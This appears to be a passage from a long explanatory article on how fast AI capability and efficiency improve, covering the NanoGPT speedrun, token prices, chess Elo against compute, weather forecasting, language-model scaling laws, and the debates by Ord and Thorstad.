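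A later project, nanochat, matches GPT-2's performance for about $70, or 1/600 of the original cost, according to Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Mintlify, which hosts the project's instructions, gives a training time of around three hours. If software alone had improved ten-fold a year over the seven years since GPT-2, the job would cost less than a cent. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on the subject, uses nanochat to check the high estimates and doesn't believe them. They are clearly wrong for small models, though they could still be right for the largest ones if the gains grow with scale.

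### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed record of software efficiency comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28. Contestants may change almost anything about the model and the training method, but not the chips, the text or the target. Karpathy's code set the starting time of 45 minutes on 28 May 2024. METR (2026) reports that by April 2026, after 82 records, the time had fallen to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain.

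*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) gives exact dates for the contest's early records. Together with later reports, these dates show when each doubling of speed occurred.

| Speed-up | Time to beat | When contestants passed it | Time since the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 22.5 minutes | 11 October 2024 | 4½ months |
| 4-fold | 11.3 minutes | 3 November 2024 | 23 days |
| 8-fold | 5.6 minutes | 19 November 2024 | 16 days |
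| 16-fold | 2.8 minutes | between July and about October 2025 | 8 to 11 months |
| 32-fold | 1.4 minutes | March or April 2026 | 5 to 10 months |

The sixteen-fold gain therefore took between 13 and 17 months instead of six years, but the rate was far from constant. The record reached 2.93 minutes in January 2025, a 15-fold gain. *Modded-NanoGPT* re-timed that run at almost exactly three minutes after a change in the rules. According to *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time stayed near three minutes until July and then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds in three months. A forecaster looking at the record in November 2024 would have expected a doubling every few weeks, but by June 2025 the same forecaster might have expected no more doublings at all.

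The contest progressed quickly at first because contestants could borrow so much existing research and software. METR (2026) sorted the records by where the main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from published research or existing software made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas that contestants adapted made it 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times as fast. Only one of the first twenty records relied on a new invention, a method called Muon for adjusting the model after each training step. About a third of the later records relied on new inventions. In November 2024, one contestant cut the training time from 7.2 minutes to 5.0, largely by switching to a newly released software library.

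Later gains took more human effort. METR asked two leading contestants how long their improvements had taken, and had an AI model estimate the rest from the code. The total for the contest came to about 1,650 hours, or some $250,000 at $150 an hour. The first fourteen-fold gain cost around $50,000 of that, and the next 2.3-fold gain about $200,000. Since early 2025, each further 1% improvement has taken roughly 16 hours, or $2,500.

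That figure is very uncertain. The two contestants had to remember how long they had spent on dead ends, and the AI model's estimates for their records were about 37% lower than their own. The total also leaves out the work of the outside researchers whose ideas they used. But the number of hours needed for each 1% improvement stayed surprisingly steady as the record time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Halving the time takes about seventy improvements of 1%, so at this rate each doubling of speed would take around 1,100 hours of work.

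AI systems may soon change the price. In METR's trials, the best AI agents of mid-2026 found improvements worth 1% to 1.5%, about as much as one or two human contributions. In October, *TasteVal* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at lower cost on four research tasks.

By May 2026 the record stood at 81.2 seconds, after three Yale students cut it by 0.6 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), written by one of the students, describes their work. A saving that small may be of little use outside the contest. Some improvements suit only this one small model, but others have been used elsewhere. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon, for example. When the organisers applied the methods of October 2024 to a model twelve times the size, they cut its training cost 2.5-fold, from $576 to $233. The same methods had brought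 a gain of about 3.5-fold on the small model.

Because so much of the early speed-up was catching up, Gundlach spreads the whole gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6-fold a year for a model of fixed size trained on fixed data. At that rate, software efficiency doubles about every eighteen months and grows 17-fold in six years, almost exactly the forecast sixteen-fold. Including better data raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

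| Estimate of software efficiency | Gain a year | Gain in six years | Time to grow sixteen-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language models, fixed data (Gundlach) | 1.6-fold | 17-fold | 5.9 years |
| AlexNet-level image recognition (OpenAI) | 1.7-fold | 23-fold | 5.3 years |
| Small language models, with better data (Gundlach) | 2.2-fold | about 110-fold | 3.5 years |
| Language models (Epoch, MIT and Northeastern) | 2.8-fold | about 480-fold | 2.7 years |
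| Language models, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 14 months |

### The price of using a model

Most people pay to use a model rather than train one, and the price is usually set per million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Altman's figure of a ten-fold yearly fall refers to this price at a fixed level of ability. At that rate, a given ability would become sixteen times cheaper in about 14 months and a million times cheaper in six years.

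How fast prices fall depends heavily on which ability a buyer wants. A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a chosen score on each of several tests. These prices fell between nine-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, a sixteen-fold fall would take between about five and 15 months. The steepest falls covered short periods, so they are a poor basis for a six-year forecast, as is OpenAI's three-month result for Dota 2.

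*Densing Law of LLMs*, a paper by researchers in China, measures efficiency by model size, meaning the number of parameters, or values that training adjusts. For each model, it estimates how large a model from a reference series would have to be to perform equally well. If a model with 2 billion parameters performs like a reference model with 8 billion, its "capability density" is four. The paper found that the highest density among openly available models doubled about every three and a half months. That is again sixteen-fold in 14 months, close to Altman's rate. Because density is a ratio of two sizes, a sixteen-fold increase means specifically that a model one-sixteenth the size can get the same test score.

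The price-performance of AI chips has been improving about 1.5-fold a year, so if the price of the same result falls ten-fold in a year, other factors must account for the remaining 6.7-fold. Smaller models contribute because the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. Better serving software also lowers the price by running the model for many customers at once, storing its numbers less precisely and keeping the chips busy. The seller can also accept a smaller profit.

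Published prices don't show how much each of these contributes. A ten-fold fall could come from chips that are 1.5 times as cost-effective, a model a third of the size, software that gets 1.5 times as much work out of each chip, and a one-third cut in the seller's margin and overheads as a share of the price. Only the first two could plausibly repeat year after year. A company that keeps its chips busy half the time can at most double their output by removing the idle time, and a company that sells at cost has no profit to give up. A price war can therefore look like technical progress for a year or two, and a forecast based on those years would be too optimistic.

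Cheaper tokens don't always mean smaller bills, either. The price of last year's ability falls steeply, but someone who always buys the best model may end up paying more. Redwood Research points out that the leading models' cost per task has risen sharply, because they now take on longer tasks and use far more tokens on each. It doesn't consider this a barrier to automation. The leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a human worker on the longest tasks they can finish half the time, and that share hasn't grown as the tasks have become longer.

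### What a sixteen-fold saving buys

A sixteen-fold fall in the price of a given ability does not make AI sixteen times more able. The network that matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, for example, mislabelled about as many photographs. Efficiency can still lead to greater ability, depending on what the developer or user does with the savings.

A user could run sixteen copies of the model, which helps only with jobs it can already do, or make more attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 10% of the time, and its attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts is then 81%. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance is 15%, and if it never succeeds, more attempts don't help. Models also tend to repeat their mistakes, so real gains are usually smaller than this calculation suggests. The user also has to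 recognise the right answer. That is easy for a computer program with good tests, but with a business plan, the user may have to read and judge all sixteen versions.

The developer can also train a larger model. If new methods need one-sixteenth of the compute for the same result, the old compute budget can achieve what once took sixteen times as much. Researchers call that larger amount effective compute. The larger model should be better than the old one if the new methods still work at that size, though some of the speedrun's tricks probably would not. How much better depends on how ability rises with compute, which no measure of efficiency can show.

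## Chess and weather forecasting: exponential computing power, steady gains

People have rated chess programs for decades, so chess shows more clearly than most tasks how ability rises with computing power. The programs' computing power grew exponentially over that time, while their ratings rose by about the same number of points each year. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in Go, weather forecasting and other fields.

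### Fifty Elo points a year

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will split the points when they play each other, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 100 higher should score 64% of the points, and one rated 400 higher should score 91%. In December 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program (or engine). It won 28 and drew 72, a score of 64%, which suggests it was about 100 Elo points stronger.

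The computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the ratings of chess engines from the 1980s onwards in January 2018, as part of a series of posts for Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. The ratings formed an almost straight line, rising about 50 points a year. He used the version of Moore's law in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, in which computing power doubles every eighteen months. At that rate, computing power grew about a million-fold in thirty years, or twenty doublings, while the ratings rose by about 1,500 points. Each doubling therefore came with a gain of about 75 points, partly due to better algorithms.

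The Swedish association SSDF played chess engines against one another for four decades, and its records fit Felten's line. The top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,586 on the association's final list (Sandin, 2023, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*), an average gain of 50 points a year.

Part of the reason is that engines choose moves by looking ahead through possible replies, and the number of positions multiplies with every move. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead then means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. A computer ten times as fast can search one move further, and one sixteen times as fast can search only about 1.2 moves further. Real engines skip most of the bad moves, but the computation needed to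 look further ahead still grows exponentially.

### Is a straight line really exponential growth?

Some of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in quality. In his reply, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, he accepted the mathematics behind the objection. He described a second score, "ExpElo", which uses the Elo rating as an exponent. It predicts the same results as Elo, but from the ratio of two scores instead of the difference. An engine that gains a fixed number of Elo points every year gains a fixed percentage in ExpElo.

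Exponentiating any steadily rising score gives one that grows exponentially, and taking the logarithm turns it back into a straight line. We therefore can't tell from the shape of a graph whether AI is improving exponentially without an argument that one scale is the natural one.

Felten measured chess skill by Elo rating. Chess officials adopted Elo long before it featured in arguments about AI, and the US Chess Federation groups players into 200-point classes. This is fair evidence of how players think about skill, but it mostly shows that the convention is useful. A 200-point lead means an expected score of 76% at any level, but it doesn't follow that going from 2,800 to 3,000 takes the same increase in skill as going from 1,000 to 1,200.

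One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that chess offers only a ranking of players from worse to better, so any number attached to that ranking is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong.

The objectors' scale is still worth trying because it gives "sixteen times better" a definite meaning. Suppose we measure improvement by the odds, a ratio scale that gives the number of points the stronger player expects for each point the weaker one gets. A lead of d Elo points gives odds of 10 to the power d/400, so sixteen-fold odds require a lead of about 482 points. An engine that much better than its predecessor would be expected to take 16 of every 17 points, or 94%.

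At 50 points a year, a sixteen-fold gain in the odds takes nearly ten years. In six years an engine would gain 300 points, which multiplies the odds by 5.6 and gives an expected score of 85%. The odds double about every 29 months, so chess engines did improve exponentially on this scale, but much more slowly than under the eighteen-month rule.

Even this result depends on the choice of scale. The square of the odds predicts the same game results, and on that scale a gain of 241 points would be sixteen-fold, which engines would achieve in less than five years. The odds are easier to interpret than their square, but game results provide no reason to prefer either.

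### The ceiling of perfect play

No engine can play better than perfectly, so each of these scales has a highest possible rating. Felten showed this with an imaginary player who picks a wrong move 1% of the time, in games that last fifty moves for each side. The player averages one mistake every two games, so at least half the games contain no mistake. In those games the player should score evenly against a perfect opponent, and so take at least 25% of the points overall. A player with that score is rated no more than 200 points below the perfect opponent.

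Felten cited research in which Ken Regan estimated a perfect player's rating at around 3,600. Stockfish was then at about 3,400 and AlphaZero perhaps at 3,500, so Felten predicted that progress would level off within a few years. Improving an engine's odds sixteen-fold takes about 482 rating points, so if Regan's figure is right, no engine already above about 3,118 can do it.

The prediction held up well on the SSDF list. The top rating rose from 3,406 at the end of 2017 to 3,573 at the end of 2020, or 56 points a year. It rose only 13 points over the next three years. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), the top three engines were within one point of one another. The engine Lc0 reached 3,610 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), but after more games it had fallen to 3,586 by December. On the final list, as Sandin reported, the top twelve engines were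 within 39 points, and most of their ratings had error margins of 25 points or more.

However, a plateau can be temporary. The top SSDF rating also barely moved between 2008 and 2013, from 3,238 to 3,241, while the testers kept using the same hardware. It then rose a further 330 points in the next seven years.

Stockfish's developers also report continuing gains. In self-play, Stockfish 16 beat version 15 by up to 50 points, versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 points on the version before, and version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44. On the SSDF list, by contrast, version 16 was only 9 points ahead of version 15. Playing a program against its predecessor tends to exaggerate small improvements, and "up to" refers to the most favourable test. Added together, the four gains would put Stockfish about 160 points above Regan's ceiling, so they probably don't carry over fully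 to games against other opponents. The ceiling may also be higher than he estimated.

Other rating lists can't settle the matter, because each has its own zero point. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, and at 3,829 in another variant. An international master in correspondence chess suggested a better test in a comment on Felten's post. Programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so they could count how often an engine playing without its lookup tables makes a mistake in those positions.

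Engines can also keep getting more efficient after their ratings level off. According to the Stockfish project, version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. A user checking a thousand games will notice the difference in speed, even if neither version ever loses to a human.

### The same pattern in five fields

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same relationship in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, they compared performance records with the compute used and found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each ten-fold increase in compute. The table converts their estimates to gains per doubling and per sixteen-fold increase in compute.

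| Field | Gain from doubling compute | Gain from sixteen-fold compute | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 73 Elo points | 291 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 74 Elo points | 296 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error falls 0.1 °F | error falls 0.4 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 2 points out of 100 | 8 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 13 percentage points | 52 percentage points | 85% |

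The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points for each ten-fold increase in computing power. This is close to the 200 points that the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected from each ten-fold gain in speed when they planned its hardware.

These figures allow a stricter test of the forecast's third assumption, that capability grows at the hardware rate. Sixteen times the compute adds 291 points, which multiplies the odds by about 5.3. So even when measured in odds, the scale on which progress in chess is exponential, capability grows more slowly than compute.

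Weather forecasts have also improved steadily while computing power has grown exponentially. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times as much computing. The US weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power by about 48% a year from 1956 to 2017, close to the price-performance trend for today's AI chips. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts roughly halved over 45 years, from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

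Making those forecasts sixteen times as accurate would mean cutting the error from 3.0 °F to about 0.2 °F. At the measured rate, this would take roughly 300 million times as much compute and about fifty years. The trend almost certainly can't last that long, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

### How much of the progress came from compute

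The last column of the table shows how closely performance followed compute, not how much of the progress compute caused. Programmers were improving their algorithms while the hardware got faster, and a fitted line can't separate the two effects. The paper acknowledges this by crediting compute together with the algorithms needed to use it.

Better software must have contributed far more than 12% of the gains in computer chess, even though compute explains 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single home computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that checked 200 million positions a second.

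The researchers ran a harder test, comparing the change in performance from one record to the next with the change in compute. In chess, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute fell from 242 points to 93, and compute explained only 3% of the variation. In Go, the estimate held up at 209 points. In weather forecasting, only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear effect. The researchers consider this test severe, since programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine, and they rely more on engineers' experiments, such as NOAA's trials in which a forecast runs for longer than usual to see whether it improves.

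The oil result is the weakest. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies, but had too little data for two of them and didn't trust the figures for a third. That left BP, whose computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. They estimated that each ten-fold increase raised the success rate of exploratory offshore wells by 43 percentage points, while the loss of easy sites lowered it by 14 points a year. Over the whole period, computing would have added about 228 points and the loss of easy sites would have subtracted 294. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the estimates can describe only small changes.

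In protein folding, where programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, the researchers went through about 200 papers and found only five from which they could estimate compute. Two of the five systems were versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network. These differed from the other three in methods as well as compute, so some of the 6.7 points that the researchers attribute to each ten-fold increase in compute probably came from better methods.

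A second analysis in the same paper supports this. It measured how much one program, Rosetta, improved with more compute. On the hardest class of protein, the gain from ten times the compute was 3% according to the text, though the accompanying table implies about a tenth of that. Even 3% is less than half the gain suggested by the comparison between different systems.

### What learned systems changed

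AlphaFold shows how far a new method can exceed an old trend. In the 2018 round of the contest that scores protein-structure predictions, its first version had a median of about 59 out of 100 on the hardest class of protein. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 scored about 87. At 6.7 points for each ten-fold increase in compute, compute alone would have had to grow more than 10,000-fold to produce that gain.

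In weather forecasting, machine learning has mainly reduced the computing needed to produce a forecast. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, released in 2023, was trained on 39 years of weather data and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. In the company's tests, it beat the leading European physics-based model on about 90% of the measures. In 2025, the European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one.

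The improvement in accuracy was modest compared with the reduction in compute, and the new systems still depend on the old ones. Scientists had already done much of the heavy computing when they used a physics-based model to reconstruct the past weather that GraphCast was trained on. Still, anyone who used NOAA's trend in 2022 to estimate the compute needed for a better forecast would have been wrong by a very large factor.

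Chess and Go suggest that a new method helps more when there is more room for improvement. AlphaZero's 100-point lead over Stockfish equaled about two years of ordinary progress. Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, but the first version to use one was only 18 points above its predecessor on the final SSDF list. In Go, which had been much harder for computers, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,135 on Thompson and colleagues' scale, compared with 3,800 for the best human. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had combined a new method with roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, so the method wasn't the only cause of the jump.

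### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses these results to question a much bolder forecast than a sixteen-fold gain. According to the singularity hypothesis, AI systems that can improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, including bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Another, based on Thompson and colleagues' work, is that exponential growth in computing has brought "at best" linear growth in performance.

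Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972. He argues that anyone who believes they are should explain what kind of intelligence they mean and why more of it would bring the powers that the hypothesis predicts.

Felten had made a similar argument in 2018. He supposed that designing better machines was like chess, so that a machine's skill at design rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Each generation would still improve on the last, but intelligence after time T would be roughly proportional to T multiplied by the logarithm of T. That growth is only slightly faster than linear and far too slow to be an intelligence explosion.

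Both arguments are good reasons to reject the idea that capability automatically keeps pace with hardware. They are less convincing as forecasts that intelligence will rise slowly, because they depend on the scales people happened to choose. Thorstad treats Elo as a rough guide to intelligence, but the same games show exponential growth when measured by the odds of winning. He invites his opponents to supply other measures that grow exponentially, and METR's measure of task length, published the following year, is one candidate.

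New methods are a more serious problem for Thorstad. The trends in the five fields mix many generations of software, and AlphaFold 2 shows that a single new method can match the gain from several powers of ten more compute. If AI systems became good at finding such methods, performance could rise much faster than hardware trends suggest. Thorstad answers that discoveries also get harder to find, and that a few sharp jumps don't show that jumps will keep coming. This is a fair reply to a prediction of endless acceleration, but it is much weaker against a forecast for the next six years, which one or two large jumps could overturn.

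Economic models can also count against Thorstad's argument. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024), a digest of Thorstad's paper, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI pointed out that standard models of economic growth can produce accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find. This happens if AI can do most of the work that people do and the proceeds pay for more AI. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason to demand strong evidence, and that his paper was about intelligence, not the economy.

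The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Thorstad quotes, suggested that a 10% increase in the abilities behind intelligence might produce a next generation that improves by much more than 10%. His example was Alan Turing, whose advantage in design ability over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the start of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also doubts that Turing's advantage in design was small, and notes that people more intelligent than Turing didn't invent the computer.

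The fields that Thompson and colleagues studied provide better evidence for large effects. They cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, so improving forecast accuracy by a fraction of a degree can be worth paying for. In chess, an engine rated 150 Elo points below the world champion should take about 30% of the points in a match. If it improved by a steady 50 points a year, it would be 150 points ahead after six years, with an expected score of 70%. The 300-point gain would be the same as in any other six years at that rate, but the engine would now be expected to win the match.

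## Language-model training: what sixteen times the computing power buys

Developers of language models can predict fairly accurately how more computing power will change a model's loss, but they are much worse at predicting what the lower loss will let the model do. Sixteen times the computing power lowers loss by a modest percentage, much as it adds a modest number of Elo points in chess, but some small drops in loss have come with large gains in ability.

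### Loss and the 2020 scaling law

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. The loss is about 3 if the model always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20, and zero if it is always certain and right.

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating loss to compute, model size or data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law in compute:

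L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant, which cancels out when we compare two budgets. Sixteen times the compute multiplies the loss by 16^−0.05, or 0.87, so the loss falls by 13%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a million-fold increase. With a doubling every eighteen months, that would take thirty years. At the recent growth rate of training compute, about five-fold a year, it would take nearly nine years.

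The percentage improvement depends on the choice of scale, as it did with Elo ratings, even though loss has a true zero. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict. If sixteen times the compute lowers a model's loss from 3 to 2.61, a fall of 13%, its perplexity on the same text falls from 20 to 13.6, or by 32%.

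### The loss that no model can remove

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated this unavoidable part by training more than 400 models. Their formula became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built to test their conclusions:

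L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The predicted loss cannot fall below 1.69. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so sixteen times the compute is enough to train a model with four times as many parameters on four times as many tokens.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. Sixteen times the compute would bring the loss to 1.85, or 0.16 above the floor. This would cut the loss above the floor by about a third, but the total loss by only 4%. A perfect predictor of text would reach the floor, which is 13% below Chinchilla's loss.

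Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered much of the data from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula's original numbers fitted the data badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. Their version has a floor of 1.82 and slightly faster returns.

| Measure | Effect of sixteen times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
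|---|---|---|
| Total loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | falls 13% | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Loss above the floor (Hoffmann and colleagues) | falls by about a third | about 90-fold |
| Loss above the floor (Besiroglu and colleagues) | falls 39% | about 50-fold |

The 2020 exponent still turns up because nearly all studies that leave out the floor find a value of about 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Recent work usually includes the floor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) starts from the 2022 formula, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) teaches a simpler version with a floor and a single power law. The textbook recommends treating the law as a local description of the data, since the exponent can vary between settings.

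OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, using a formula that includes a minimum loss. But when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times as much compute, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

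Chinchilla's recipe, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, aims for the lowest loss from a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now train smaller models on far more text per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A company with sixteen times the compute may therefore accept a smaller drop in loss in return for lower running costs.

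### Lu's efficiency doublings

The scaling laws relate loss to compute but don't include the time it takes to get that compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) adds calendar time. Lu reads the C in the formula as "logical compute", the arithmetic that a plain version of the model would need, regardless of any shortcuts engineers take. The energy needed for that arithmetic depends on efficiency, which can improve through better chips, lower-precision numbers, leaner model designs or better use of the hardware.

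Suppose a developer spends the same physical resources every year, while efficiency doubles β times a year. The share of the removable loss that is left after t years is then:

X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^−κ

The part inside the outer brackets is the total compute the developer has accumulated, counting the starting amount as 1. The exponent κ sets how much a given increase in compute reduces loss. Lu uses 0.063, so each doubling of compute cuts the removable loss by about 4%. Lu's baseline for β is 0.5, a doubling every two years. A second curve uses 0.75, which matches the 16-month doubling that OpenAI measured for image recognition.

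The formula gives these results over two six-year periods:

| Efficiency doubles | Fall in removable loss, years 0–6 | Further fall, years 6–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 4% |
| Every two years | 18% | 13% |
| Every 18 months | 20% | 16% |
| Every 16 months | 21% | 18% |

Without doublings, the developer adds the same amount of compute each year to a growing total. The total grows seven-fold in the first six years but less than two-fold in the next six, and progress nearly stops. With regular doublings, the total eventually grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, so the removable loss also falls by a nearly constant percentage. Lu therefore compares the doublings to Moore's law and concludes that AI scaling can't continue without them.

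The curves probably understate progress because Lu applies an exponent of 0.063 to the loss above the floor, although that value is close to those researchers get when they ignore the floor. Lu's own formula for this exponent, κ, gives about 0.15 with the Chinchilla exponents. At that value, doubling efficiency every eighteen months would remove 42% of the loss above the floor in six years.

The conclusion also depends on a fixed yearly budget. Developers have increased their spending rapidly, so for some years they could have made progress without any gain in efficiency. Lu accepts that larger clusters can supply part of the growth, but the argument becomes much stronger once budgets stop growing. Lu also accepts that AI has no agreed doubling time. One of the paper's examples is a 280-fold fall in the price of reaching a fixed test score over two years, or about four doublings a year.

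### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks why people admire scaling laws that describe such poor returns. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With the 2020 exponent, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows anywhere near that fast.

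In his view, better software doesn't improve the returns on computing power. If researchers cut the compute needed for every result to a third, the developer saves money, but each improvement still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one. This is right if the new method helps equally at every scale. But Epoch AI's review of software efficiency estimates found that some methods help more in larger training runs. Those methods do improve the returns.

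Ord's measure also counts the unavoidable loss as inaccuracy. Under the Chinchilla formula, even a perfect model would be only about 15% more accurate than Chinchilla by this measure, so Chinchilla could never double its accuracy. Halving the removable part of the loss takes 50 to 90 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than a millionfold increase.

Ord thinks progress has been impressive over time but poor for the resources used. He thinks companies could afford to scale because they started with small budgets, and he doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. A small improvement in a technical score might also be worth a great deal of money. The case for scaling depends heavily on that possibility, because a lower loss is valuable to users mainly for what it lets the model do.

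### Small drops in loss, large gains in ability

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same amount of compute, is a good test of how much a lower loss improves performance. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's total loss is about 3% lower than Gopher's according to the Chinchilla formula, and about 1% lower according to the corrected formula. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

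Chinchilla made nearly a fifth fewer mistakes on the exam, and its removable loss was lower by a similar amount, 14% to 19% depending on the formula. One pair of models can't establish a rule, but the comparison shows that a 1% or 3% fall in total loss can accompany a much larger fall in mistakes.

The GPT models also show the effect of more compute, though less clearly. According to Forethought, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Kaplan's formula predicts a 19% fall in loss for each step. Ord agrees that users could easily see the difference, but notes that we would normally expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

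A 70-fold increase in compute, the step from one GPT generation to the next, is about six doublings. A sixteen-fold increase is four, or roughly two-thirds of that step. That would be a substantial improvement, but past gains between generations also came partly from better data and methods. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model, scores far higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with the same training compute. Attributing the whole difference between an old model and a new one to compute therefore overstates its effect.

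Revenue is another possible measure of what users get. OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader asked whether this resolved the paradox. Ord doubted that tripling compute caused revenue to triple, since revenue also depends on competition, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that rising revenue paid for the compute. The graphs don't show which explanation is right.

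### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Scaling laws for loss describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems with answers that a computer can check, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs. Researchers usually judge both methods by success rates instead of loss.

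OpenAI released a chart showing how the success rate of o1, its first reasoning model, rose with more thinking and more reinforcement-learning (RL) training on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates from the chart that a hundred times as much thinking raised the success rate from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, sixteen times as much thinking would add about 36 percentage points and sixteen times as much RL training would add about 20, as long as the success rate is neither very low nor very high.

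RL would need about 10,000 times the compute to raise the rate from 20% to 80%. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 shows a similar rise, from 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Thinking gives a better return than training, but its cost recurs with every answer, while a developer pays for training once. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that recent progress had come mainly from this recurring spending. In one of his examples, RL let a model make good use of reasoning chains about 30 times as long, and the longer chains contributed much more than the RL did by itself.

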